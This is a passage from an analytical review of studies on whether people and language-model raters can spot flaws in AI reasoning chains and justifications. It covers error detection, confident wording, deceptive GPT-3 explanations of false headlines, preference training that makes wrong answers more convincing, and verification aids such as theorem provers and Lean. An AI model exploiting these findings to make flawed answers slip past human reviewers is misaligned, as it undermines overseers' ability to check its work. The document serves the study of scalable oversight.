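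The same six models had trouble with omissions when asked the participants' question about an error. They caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The wording of the question made a big difference. In a separate check, a model asked only whether there was an error caught 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of clean chains. When given definitions of the three errors, it caught 79% at the same false-alarm rate. When also told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half the clean chains.

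The definitions made the model better at telling the chains apart, raising d′ from about 0.35 to 1.65 by the same arithmetic. Adding the instruction to look for missing premises lowered d′ to about 1.3 and mostly made the model more likely to judge any chain flawed. Park and colleagues didn't test whether people respond the same way.

### Clean arguments for opposite verdicts

The researchers prepared each scenario with both a correct and an incorrect verdict. The clean chains therefore include pairs about the same picture and sentence, one concluding that the behaviour is acceptable and the other that it isn't. Both verdicts can't be true, so at least one chain in each pair must have a false premise (perhaps an unstated moral rule) or premises that don't guarantee its verdict.

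So "clean" doesn't mean deductively valid, even though the instructions called for steps that follow logically. The suitcase chain gives its verdict default support at best. Taking another passenger's suitcase is normally wrong, but it wouldn't be if she had asked the man to carry it, and both premises would still be true.

This makes the false alarms hard to interpret. Participants reported an error in 4% of clean chains with correct verdicts and in 27% of those with incorrect ones. Park and colleagues think some people treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. That inference is sound if the argument is meant to guarantee its conclusion, but not if it gives only default support, since an exception can then make the conclusion false even if the reasoning has no mistake. Whether participants were wrong to report errors in that 27% depends on which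 kind of argument they thought they were reading, and they weren't asked.

For all four kinds of chain, participants reported errors more often when the verdict was incorrect, by 17 to 27 percentage points. Since participants didn't choose which chain they saw, the verdict probably caused the increase. Much of the increase looks like a change of criterion, with people more willing to report an error when they dislike the result. This resembles belief bias in the reasoning experiments.

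In the split figures, people also seemed better at telling chains with omissions from clean ones when the verdict was correct (a d′ of about 1.3) than when it was incorrect (about 0.6). But the 4% for clean chains is only about four people, if the groups were equal in size. If eight had reported an error, the d′ of 1.3 would drop to about 0.9.

Participants missed 69% of the omissions in arguments for correct verdicts. When an AI system is usually right, most of the flawed arguments its reviewers read will have correct conclusions. Missing these flaws does no immediate harm, but reviewers may come to trust a way of arguing that will fail on a harder case.

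Participants who noticed an error in a flawed chain rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 out of 7 on average, and their trust in the system at 1.99. Those who missed it averaged 4.08 and 3.12, close to the ratings for clean chains. It isn't clear whether participants noticed the error or disagreed with the verdict first. They answered the question about errors before rating their agreement, so finding an error may have made them doubt the verdict. But they had already read the verdict, and agreeing with it may have made them look less hard for errors. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

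### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the chains sounded. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "seems", confident ones used words like "definitely" and "obvious", and neutral ones fell in between. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement with the verdict or trust in the system.

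The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses error detection, especially for omissions. A simpler possible explanation is that it made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good chains from flawed ones. The three percentages average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of chain (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). They therefore seem to include the clean chains, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms.

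Either way, reviewers who read confident text will probably report fewer of its flaws.

### Explanations for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured belief instead of error reports. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation, such as "This is false because…".

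GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote two explanations for every headline, one for each label. The researchers call an explanation honest if it argues for the correct label and deceptive if it argues for the incorrect one, though the model only completed the sentence it received and had no intention to deceive.

The table gives the average ratings implied by the paper's regression estimates, which describe how each feature of the feedback was related to belief.

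| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no explanation | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Incorrect label, no explanation | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Incorrect label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

An incorrect label alone shifted belief in the wrong direction, by 0.7 points for false headlines and 1.0 for true ones. Adding an explanation shifted it another quarter of a point. Most of the effect therefore came from people accepting the label without an explanation. In a parallel experiment, 610 other people rated trivia statements, and explanations for incorrect labels had no reliable extra effect.

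The researchers also sorted the explanations into logically valid and invalid ones, which makes this the closest of the four experiments to a test of support. But they define "valid" in two ways. Early in the paper, they call an explanation valid if it directly supports the claim. In the results, they call it valid if its truth guarantees that the label is true, and invalid if its truth is independent of whether the label is true.

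To show the difference, their introduction describes an imaginary AI system that defends the headline "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis" by explaining that two processes used in making vaccines release greenhouse gases. Even if that were true, the headline wouldn't follow, since power stations and cars could release far more. But the explanation isn't independent of the headline either, because vaccine production could hardly be the leading cause if it released nothing. Probable and default support fall between necessary implication and independence, and the definitions in the results don't cover them.

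When the AI called a false headline true, participants believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid. Danry and colleagues report an effect of −0.35 (p = 0.02), which measures how much more invalidity mattered for deceptive explanations than for honest ones. They estimate a smaller direct difference between valid and invalid deceptive explanations, with average belief at about 2.58 for valid ones and 2.35 for invalid ones.

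That 2.35 is almost the same as the 2.39 for false headlines that the AI called true without giving a reason. Participants seem to have given the invalid explanations no weight but believed the label as much as when it came without one. Danry and colleagues write that invalid deceptive explanations didn't affect people's belief in false headlines. This may be true of the explanations, but the AI's incorrect labels still affected belief.

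For true headlines that the AI called false, invalidity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46), and it had no significant effect for trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical explanation to be convinced of something false, but not to doubt something true. That is possible, but there were only 28 headlines, so each average depends on a handful of explanations that may have differed in other ways too. The paper also describes its analysis inconsistently. According to the text, the analysis included only ratings made after an explanation, but the results table lists 11,780 ratings, the total with and without explanations.

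If the effect is real, people can respond to whether a reason has any bearing on a conclusion. Telling whether a reason is relevant is much easier than telling whether it guarantees the conclusion or only makes it very likely. Participants also rated only the headlines, not the explanations.

When the AI gave deceptive explanations for false headlines, people who said they knew more about the topic tended to believe the headlines more. However, they rated their own knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, which may have made some of them feel better informed.

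### Examples, highlights and rules

Judging by its title, an earlier paper seems to address different kinds of support directly. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) compared inductive, abductive and deductive explanations. In one study, 659 people identified handwritten digits with an AI system's help. In another, 665 people decided whether reviews were positive or negative. Each person saw one style of explanation or none.

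The three names come from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described reasoning in terms of a cause, a rule and an effect. Each style gives the user some of these and leaves the rest to be worked out or checked. If the AI says that a handwritten digit is a 7, the explanations work like this:

- An inductive explanation shows other digits that the system has treated as 7s, and the user has to infer what they have in common.
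- An abductive explanation highlights parts of the image, and the user has to decide which of them best accounts for the answer.
- A deductive explanation names features of the digit and states how they contribute to the answer, and the user only has to decide whether to trust it.

All three styles give only probable or default support for the answer. A deductive explanation of a review might be that "terrible" counts towards a negative verdict, but "I had heard terrible things about this place and they were all wrong" is positive. Because the styles differ only in what they leave for the user to do, the experiment can't show whether people recognise when an explanation guarantees the answer.

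Cau and colleagues report that inductive explanations led people to rely too much on the AI in both of their studies and were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong. The effects of abductive and deductive explanations depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was. Participants mostly relied on the digit or review they were judging, and they were usually too confident in their decisions.

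Examples may be persuasive because people can see the resemblance for themselves. A badly written 4 can look much like several 9s, and a user who sees the 9s next to it may not think to look for similar 4s. The examples are real and the likeness is obvious, so a reviewer who checks them will find nothing wrong.

Two other experiments, both cited by Cau and colleagues, had different results. In a nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the AI gave wrong advice, people chose correctly more often with inductive explanations than with deductive ones. In a diabetes experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, examples were only slightly more persuasive than rules, and the difference wasn't significant. The effect probably depends on which examples the system shows and how easily people can judge the case without them.

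### Is the answer right?

Zhu and colleagues asked whether justifications help people recognise wrong answers. In symbols, their balanced score is

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

Each term is the rater's accuracy on one of the four groups of answers after reading the justification. The table shows the scores for Tulu 3.1-8B, a small language model, on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The raters were three other language models.

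| Term | Answer | Judgment from the answer alone | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_FP | Wrong | Accepted | 42.4% |
| v_TN | Wrong | Rejected | 82.7% |
| v_FN | Right | Rejected | 82.7% |
| v_TP | Right | Accepted | 95.1% |

The average is about 0.76, but the raters still accepted more than half of the wrong answers that had looked right without a justification. Reviewers most need help with these answers.

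To compare these raters with people, the researchers recruited 19 university students. They first had to pass a test in which they judged AI solutions to maths problems and identified the step where each flawed solution went wrong. In the main experiment, each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. The problems came from a set of 40 at about the level of American school mathematics competitions. Students had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

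Nineteen students made 152 judgments without justifications and 152 with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications (127 judgments) and 80.9% of the time with them (123). A difference of four judgments could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that justifications made the students less accurate. But it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for students who are already good at the task.

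The students may have gained little because they could often check an answer without help. For example, someone can check whether x = 3 solves an equation by putting 3 into it, which is often quicker than following another person's algebra.

Reading a justification improved the language models' accuracy as raters about as much as reasoning for themselves did. When they had to respond immediately, they correctly judged 55.0% of answers without justifications and 84.8% of answers with them. When they could reason first, they correctly judged 85.0% of answers without justifications.

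A justification seems to help reviewers most when they can't work out the answer themselves, but they are then also badly placed to notice a flaw in the justification. Zhu and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for evidence that even explanations that add no useful information can make people more confident in wrong answers.

### More accurate models, equally convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used the language models as raters for the rest of their work. They chose settings in which the models agreed with the students at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. That leaves room for a lot of disagreement, though they call it high. The later results are therefore about how well language models can spot wrong answers, and only indirectly about people.

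The researchers followed Tulu 3.1-8B and another small model, OLMo2-7B, through several stages of training. Accuracy improved greatly, by up to 56 percentage points on the arithmetic problems. The balanced score hardly changed, and on the arithmetic problems it rose and then fell.

The fall came after preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses that people or other models prefer when they compare two. Raters who read Tulu's justifications recognised 71.7% of the wrong arithmetic answers that had looked right on their own before this training, and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all of a model's text more fluent, including its arguments for wrong answers, which removes signs that would have made a reader suspicious.

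A comparison of seven models gave a similar result. The more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. All seven are older than today's leading models, so newer ones may differ.

Differences in problem difficulty may also explain this pattern. A weak model makes many simple mistakes, such as adding two numbers wrongly. As models improve, they stop making these, and the remaining errors are on harder problems, where a reader would find them harder to spot in anyone's work. Sorting answers by whether they look right on their own only partly corrects for this, because it puts each answer into one of two groups, however hard the problem is. Researchers would need more controlled comparisons to separate the quality of the writing from the difficulty of the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing identical justifications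 across models.

They also tried choosing one of five answers to the same question, for example the shortest or the one the model rated most likely to be correct. No method consistently raised the balanced score. Choosing the answers that Llama 3.1-8B rated most likely to be correct raised its accuracy on competition problems by 4 percentage points but lowered its balanced score by 0.05.

### Two remedies

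Zhu and colleagues next rewrote the justifications while leaving the answers unchanged. Changing only the style didn't reliably help. On the arithmetic problems, numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language all worsened the balanced score, by as much as 0.08.

Adding hedges didn't help much either. The researchers ranked each model's answers by the model's confidence and added hedges to the least confident ones. If confidence were a good guide to which answers were wrong, the score should have been best when only some answers were hedged. But hedging every answer usually worked at least as well as hedging only the least confident ones.

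Two other methods did help. Both gave the reader information that was not in the original justification.

For maths, the researchers used a method they call reflect-and-rephrase. A model compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the justification to express doubt where they disagree. If one attempt divides by 4 where the others divide by 5, the model describes that step as uncertain. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 on both sets of maths problems for all three models tested. In the group where Tulu had scored 42.4%, the raters now judged about 61% correctly.

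Reflect-and-rephrase didn't work reliably for factual questions, and for Tulu it lowered the score by 0.07 on questions about common misconceptions. The researchers think this is because a calculation can be checked for consistency, while a factual justification is a set of claims that each need evidence. Several attempts may also repeat the same popular myth, and their agreement makes the myth look better supported.

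For factual questions they instead used oracle-rephrase, in which a stronger model checks each claim in the justification and the rewritten version marks those it found false or could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on both sets of factual questions. The method requires a checker that knows more than the model that wrote the justification, which reviewers of the most capable systems may not have.

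### Recognising a wrong answer is not the same as judging support

A reader who sees the note "this claim is false" in the middle of a justification has good reason to doubt the answer. But the note is about whether a premise is true, and the reader can act on it without considering what would follow if it were. Both remedies could therefore make people much better at rejecting wrong answers without making them better at judging how strongly reasons support a conclusion.

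The two abilities can lead to very different scores. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 justifications, each of which makes its answer 90% probable, and 18 of the answers are right. A reviewer who judges the support perfectly, and has no other information, will consider each answer 90% likely and accept all 20. Accepting everything always gives a balanced score of 0.5. A reviewer who has seen the answer key gets a perfect score without reading the justifications.

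Zhu and colleagues designed their score to measure whether justifications help people recognise errors, so this limitation isn't a fault. A hospital or a bank may care more about recognising errors than about whether its staff can classify arguments. But a good score on past answers doesn't show that a reviewer knows what the justification didn't establish.

To measure that knowledge, a researcher would have to keep the answer the same and change only the reasons. Every participant could read that the Java function never returns a negative number, and each could see the branch reason, the test reason or the documentation reason. The groups would then have about the same knowledge of the function and opinion of the AI.

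The researcher could ask people whether the answer might still be false if every stated reason were true. The correct response is "no" for the branch reason, provided the text gives "absolute value" a single meaning, and "yes" for the tests and the documentation. To check whether people also distinguish the tests from the documentation, the researcher could add that the documentation describes an older version of the code. That should remove the documentation's support but leave the 10,000 tests, which were run on the current version, as informative as before.

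## Trials of aids for reviewers

Zhu and colleagues' rewritten justifications helped raters recognise wrong answers by adding information, such as a note that a claim was false. Researchers have also tried keeping the content the same and changing how a reviewer works through it, by turning an AI system's comments into questions, rearranging its steps on the screen, or handing its inferences to a program that can check them.

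### Questions instead of assertions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI system's explanation of its verdict, and some saw the relevant information phrased as a question. Those who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either other group.

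Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one item in which the statement was that violent video games cause aggression and the reason was that one player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half the participants thought this was logically correct. When the system instead displayed a question about whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays violent games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the overgeneralisation.

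This question also changed the argument's conclusion. "Violent video games cause aggression" is a generic claim, which could be true even if most players stay calm. The question replaced it with a claim about anyone who plays, which would be false if even one player stayed calm. One stabbing is poor evidence for either claim, so participants were right to reject the argument, but some may have rejected it because of a conclusion that wasn't in the original argument.

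The explanations in the experiment came from a system that was always correct. Anyone who believed all of them would have made no mistakes, so the people who saw them must have ignored or rejected some. The system also built its questions from information relevant to its verdict, so a question could point to the flaw. An AI system that hasn't identified the flaw in its own argument can't direct questions at it, and a question about a sound step might distract the reviewer from the flawed one.

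Better recognition of flawed statements means a higher hit rate, which greater suspicion alone could produce. If questions raised the share of flawed arguments that people catch from 50% to 70%, but also raised the share of valid arguments that they reject from 20% to about 38%, d′ would not change. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that questions also made people want to check more sources. That is a good habit for a reviewer, but it would also fit a general increase in caution.

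A later experiment involving some of the same researchers tested conversations with AI about misinformation, rather than short questions about validity. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) compared people's performance at week 4 with week 0. They conclude that AI may help immediately but may eventually weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. This is a reason to test people again after the aid is removed, but it isn't a failed replication, because the two experiments tested different kinds of help.

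At best, a question draws a reviewer's attention to the step between the premises and the conclusion. The reviewer still has to answer the question and find any flaw it doesn't cover.

### The same steps in a different layout

A reviewer who reads a chain of thought as one block of text has to work out where each step begins and which earlier results it uses. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout makes errors easier to find. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four layouts and analysed the results of 125 of them. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long, and identified the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

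One group read plain text. The other three saw the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left of the screen, with each quantity in its own colour. On the right, one of these groups saw text one step at a time, another saw lines of simplified program code, and the third saw a graph whose arrows showed which quantities went into each calculation.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
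|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Reviewers did significantly better on both kinds of accuracy with each of the three new layouts than with plain text, but their verdict scores didn't differ significantly between the new layouts. The differences in time between pairs of layouts weren't significant either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reviewers need a graph. Separate steps, the colours or the summary may have produced most of the benefit.

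Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have made the session too long. But each student saw only one correct solution, far too few to estimate how often a layout causes false alarms. The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, because a student guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

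The statistics also contain a mistake. The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct verdicts, faulty steps and time, and three different measures would hardly ever agree so exactly. The comparisons between pairs of layouts have their own figures, so the advantage over plain text doesn't depend on that result alone.

The wrong solutions covered nine kinds of error, including wrong calculations, invented facts and missing steps. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare the layouts for each kind and find no significant difference for any of the nine. They take this to mean that the benefit is general, but the data can't establish that. Missing steps are the most relevant to judging support, and a graph might be expected to expose them, since a result with no arrows leading to it looks odd. But each student saw only one solution with a missing step,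 which gives about 31 judgments per layout. With so few, even a real difference of 12 percentage points, the overall gap between plain text and the graph, would usually go undetected.

### A preference for plans

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got a less favourable result for structure. They had GPT-5 answer questions in six formats and showed the responses to 50 people. The questions involved arithmetic, facts from several texts, or symbolic and logical puzzles. Every original answer was correct, and the researchers put one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the responses.

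| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct texts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

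The plan was the most popular format, but people who read it found the faulty step much less often than those who read a simple chain. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, more people chose the series of smaller problems than any other, although that format had the most false alarms.

These percentages come from at most 50 judgments per format, divided between correct and faulty texts, because each participant checked each format once. The false-alarm rates for the simple chain and the smaller problems are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of three judgments. The comparison is also uneven because, for the questions about facts, the researchers put errors only into the smaller problems and the template. The simple chain's advantage over the plan in finding faulty steps is too big to dismiss for these reasons, but its advantage over the smaller problems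 may not be real.

The trials also differed in what they changed: Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was displayed, while Lim and colleagues changed how GPT-5 reasoned, which altered the wording, length and number of parts. A plan adds statements about what the model is going to do, which gives readers more to check or doubt. The simple chain in Lim and colleagues' trial appeared as separate steps, so it was closer to the text that Zhou and colleagues showed one step at a time than to their plain text. Both results fit the view that separating the steps helps and that adding plans or templates doesn't.

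False alarms may explain some of the remaining difference. If structure makes people more suspicious, it will raise their scores when nine solutions in ten are wrong but cause more false alarms when many are right. An experiment that showed the graph with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions could test this.

Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. For the series of smaller problems, alpha was 0.19 for the key step and 0.05 for the supporting step, so dividing an argument into labelled parts hadn't made it clear to readers which parts played these roles.

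Layout can help a reviewer find a premise or trace where a number came from. An arrow between two steps marks a claim that one follows from the other, but that claim may be wrong. The arrow also doesn't show what the model relied on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which parts of AI reasoning texts had actually influenced which. No participant got more than half right.

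### Handing the inference to a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a conclusion from given premises. To use one on an ordinary argument, someone has to translate the argument into a formal language such as first-order logic, which has symbols for objects, their properties, and words like "not", "if", "every" and "some".

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for AI reasoning, which they describe in *Beyond Correctness*. It works in four stages:

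1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the reasoning steps and the conclusion together, so that the same word is more likely to get the same symbol throughout.
2. A theorem prover called Vampire takes the premises and adds the denial of a step. If this leads to a contradiction, no case makes the premises true and the step false, so the step follows.
3. Vampire also adds the step itself to the premises. A contradiction here means that the premises rule the step out. If neither attempt produces a contradiction, the system labels the step "unknown".
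4. The system collects the steps that follow and tests whether they are enough to prove the conclusion by themselves.

The last stage can catch omissions, which people often miss. In one test, the researchers took 50 correct chains, removed key steps and inserted irrelevant ones. The system classified all 50 correctly, while GPT-4o, asked to judge them directly, got 84% right. The problems were artificial, though, with invented words and premises such as "every lorpus is a numpus".

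The system also tests each step against the original premises rather than against the steps the model used to reach it. A model could therefore derive a step by bad logic and still have it marked correct if the step follows from the premises in some other way.

Translation into logic is the system's weak point. The system failed to analyse about 1% of cases in two collections of simple, regular sentences, but 32% in FOLIO, which is closer to everyday English. In one FOLIO case, the translation of a sentence about a song by a South Korean boy band recorded who sang it but left out that they were a boy band, which the conclusion needed. In another, "referee observer" became two different symbols, so the prover couldn't connect two premises about the same job. The translation of "either a plant or an animal" left out the implication that nothing is both.

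A reviewer would have more trouble with these errors than the researchers did. When the prover's verdict on a conclusion disagreed with the known correct answer, the system discarded the translation and tried again, up to three times in all. Someone reviewing a new answer has no known answer to compare, so many of the 32% would give wrong verdicts without any warning. (Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in FOLIO's own labels.)

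### What Lean certifies

OpenAI supplied some of its recent proofs in Lean, a language and proof assistant. Lean checks a proof that a person or model has written in full, whereas a theorem prover searches for one. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises and definitions. A reviewer can then skip the proof, which may be many pages long, and concentrate on the statement, the definitions and any axioms, which are premises that Lean accepts without proof.

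Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *ForEx* that a pass can be weak evidence for a model's answer when those axioms come from the model. They asked 15 language models to identify fallacies in statements about climate and explain their choices, then translated the explanations into Lean. For most models, more than 90% of the labels had an explanation that passed, but only about 20% of the labels matched the human ones.

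In their example, a model classifies a remark about strange things happening on Earth as a faulty generalisation. The Lean version adds a rule as an axiom: a claim is a faulty generalisation if its evidence is vague, the claim is unspecific and its conclusion is broad. The proof consists of applying this rule to three premises, which are that the remark meets these conditions. The rule is a slightly more general version of what Govier calls the associated conditional, a premise that anyone can add to any argument to make it valid. If the translations supply their own rules like this, a high pass rate is unsurprising.

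The rule also contains a mistake. It requires something to be vague but does not require that thing to be evidence for the claim, so a vague remark about football would satisfy the condition. Lean accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the rule, and only a person comparing the code with the English would notice the problem.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that the translated conclusion can be derived from the encoded premises, not that the original argument is valid. The models' low agreement with human labels isn't an error rate either. For example, one statement says only that a man named Barrie works for a climate institute. Its human label is "intentional fallacy", but 14 of the 15 models found no fallacy in it.

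### The branch reason, translated

The branch reason for the Java function takes two lines to translate. Let f(n) be the number the function returns for input n, A(m) mean "m is an absolute value", and N(m) mean "m is negative".

- Premise 1: for every n, A(f(n)).
- Premise 2: for every m, if A(m), then not N(m).
- Conclusion: for every n, not N(f(n)).

To test this, a prover assumes the conclusion is false, which means some input k gives a negative result, written N(f(k)). By premise 1, f(k) is an absolute value, so by premise 2 it isn't negative. This contradicts the assumption, so the conclusion follows.

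The prover treats A only as a symbol, so the proof works whether "absolute value" has its Java meaning or its mathematical one. The reviewer still has to discover that, with either meaning, the smallest integer can make one of the premises false.

A more careful translator would notice the two meanings and write J(m) in premise 1 for "m is a value that `Math.abs` returns", keeping A for the mathematical sense in premise 2. The proof would then fail, because nothing connects J to A. To repair it, someone would have to add "for every m, if J(m), then A(m)", and a programmer asked to approve that sentence would be much more likely to think of the exception. The translation is useful here because someone has to write down the hidden assumption.

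A proof assistant could also check this premise. If someone defines 32-bit integers and `Math.abs` exactly in Lean, nobody can prove that `Math.abs` never returns a negative number, and it is easy to prove that it returns one for the smallest integer. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the definitions match what Java does and whether the formal function matches the one in the program.

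### Why "probably" and "normally" get no certificate

The same prover would label the other two reasons for the Java answer "unknown". From "10,000 tests on random inputs gave no negative result", it can neither prove nor refute that the function never returns a negative number, and the same is true of the documentation reason. The fact that the programmer's name begins with M would also get this label, so a check for deductive validity doesn't distinguish good evidence from an irrelevant remark.

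Zheng and colleagues' system also removes sentences with words like "possible" or "not necessarily" before it translates a chain. That makes sense for problems with strict answers. But in an argument meant to make its conclusion probable, a hedge may be the only sign of how much support is being claimed.

A proof can serve as a certificate because deductive validity is monotonic. Once a program has checked that a conclusion follows from certain premises, no later discovery can invalidate the step, so nobody has to check it again. The documentation reason can't have such a certificate, because it may stop supporting the answer if somebody finds that the code has changed, even though the original premise is still true. A permanent certificate would have to guarantee that no defeater exists, which would require checking everything that might be relevant.

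Programs can still check some claims about weaker support. Assuming the test inputs are independent and evenly distributed, a proof assistant could verify how unlikely it is that 10,000 tests would all pass if the function failed on one input in every thousand. Given a list of defaults and a ranking of cases by how normal they are, a program could verify that the function's result is non-negative in all the most normal cases. Both checks deductively verify a statement about a model of the situation. The reviewer still has to decide whether the tests were random, whether the ranking is reasonable, and whether the model leaves out anything important. New information can change any of these judgments without revealing a mistake in the proof.

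### Prompts to look for exceptions

Without a certificate for default support, a reviewer can look for defeaters and keep a record of the search. Argumentation theorists have listed critical questions for common kinds of argument. For an argument from expert opinion, these include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. For the documentation reason, the questions could cover the warning signs described earlier, such as a recent change to the code. Good answers make the conclusion safer, but they can't show that the list of questions was complete.

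The 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues comes closest to testing a list of questions for reviewers. Its question about violent games was, in effect, whether someone could play them without being aggressive. But that question was written for one statement with a known flaw, while a reviewer's list has to work for arguments whose flaws nobody has found yet.

General prompts may do less to separate good arguments from bad ones. When Park and colleagues told a language model to look for missing premises, it caught more omissions but also reported errors in half the chains of reasoning that had none. People could react similarly, since in Byrne's suppression experiments, mentioning a possible obstacle stopped many participants from drawing a valid conclusion. Microsoft's design advice page *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions beside AI answers, but warns that measures against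 overreliance on AI can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users.

"What would be an unusual case?" is the right question to ask about the documentation. With a valid argument, it can only uncover a false premise, and a reviewer who doesn't realise this may reject the argument because of an exception that its premises already exclude. Reviewers therefore need to recognise which kind of support they have before they can use the answers properly. A trial could include both valid arguments and default ones, half of which have a real exception, and count how often the question leads reviewers to reject good arguments and how often it helps them catch bad ones.
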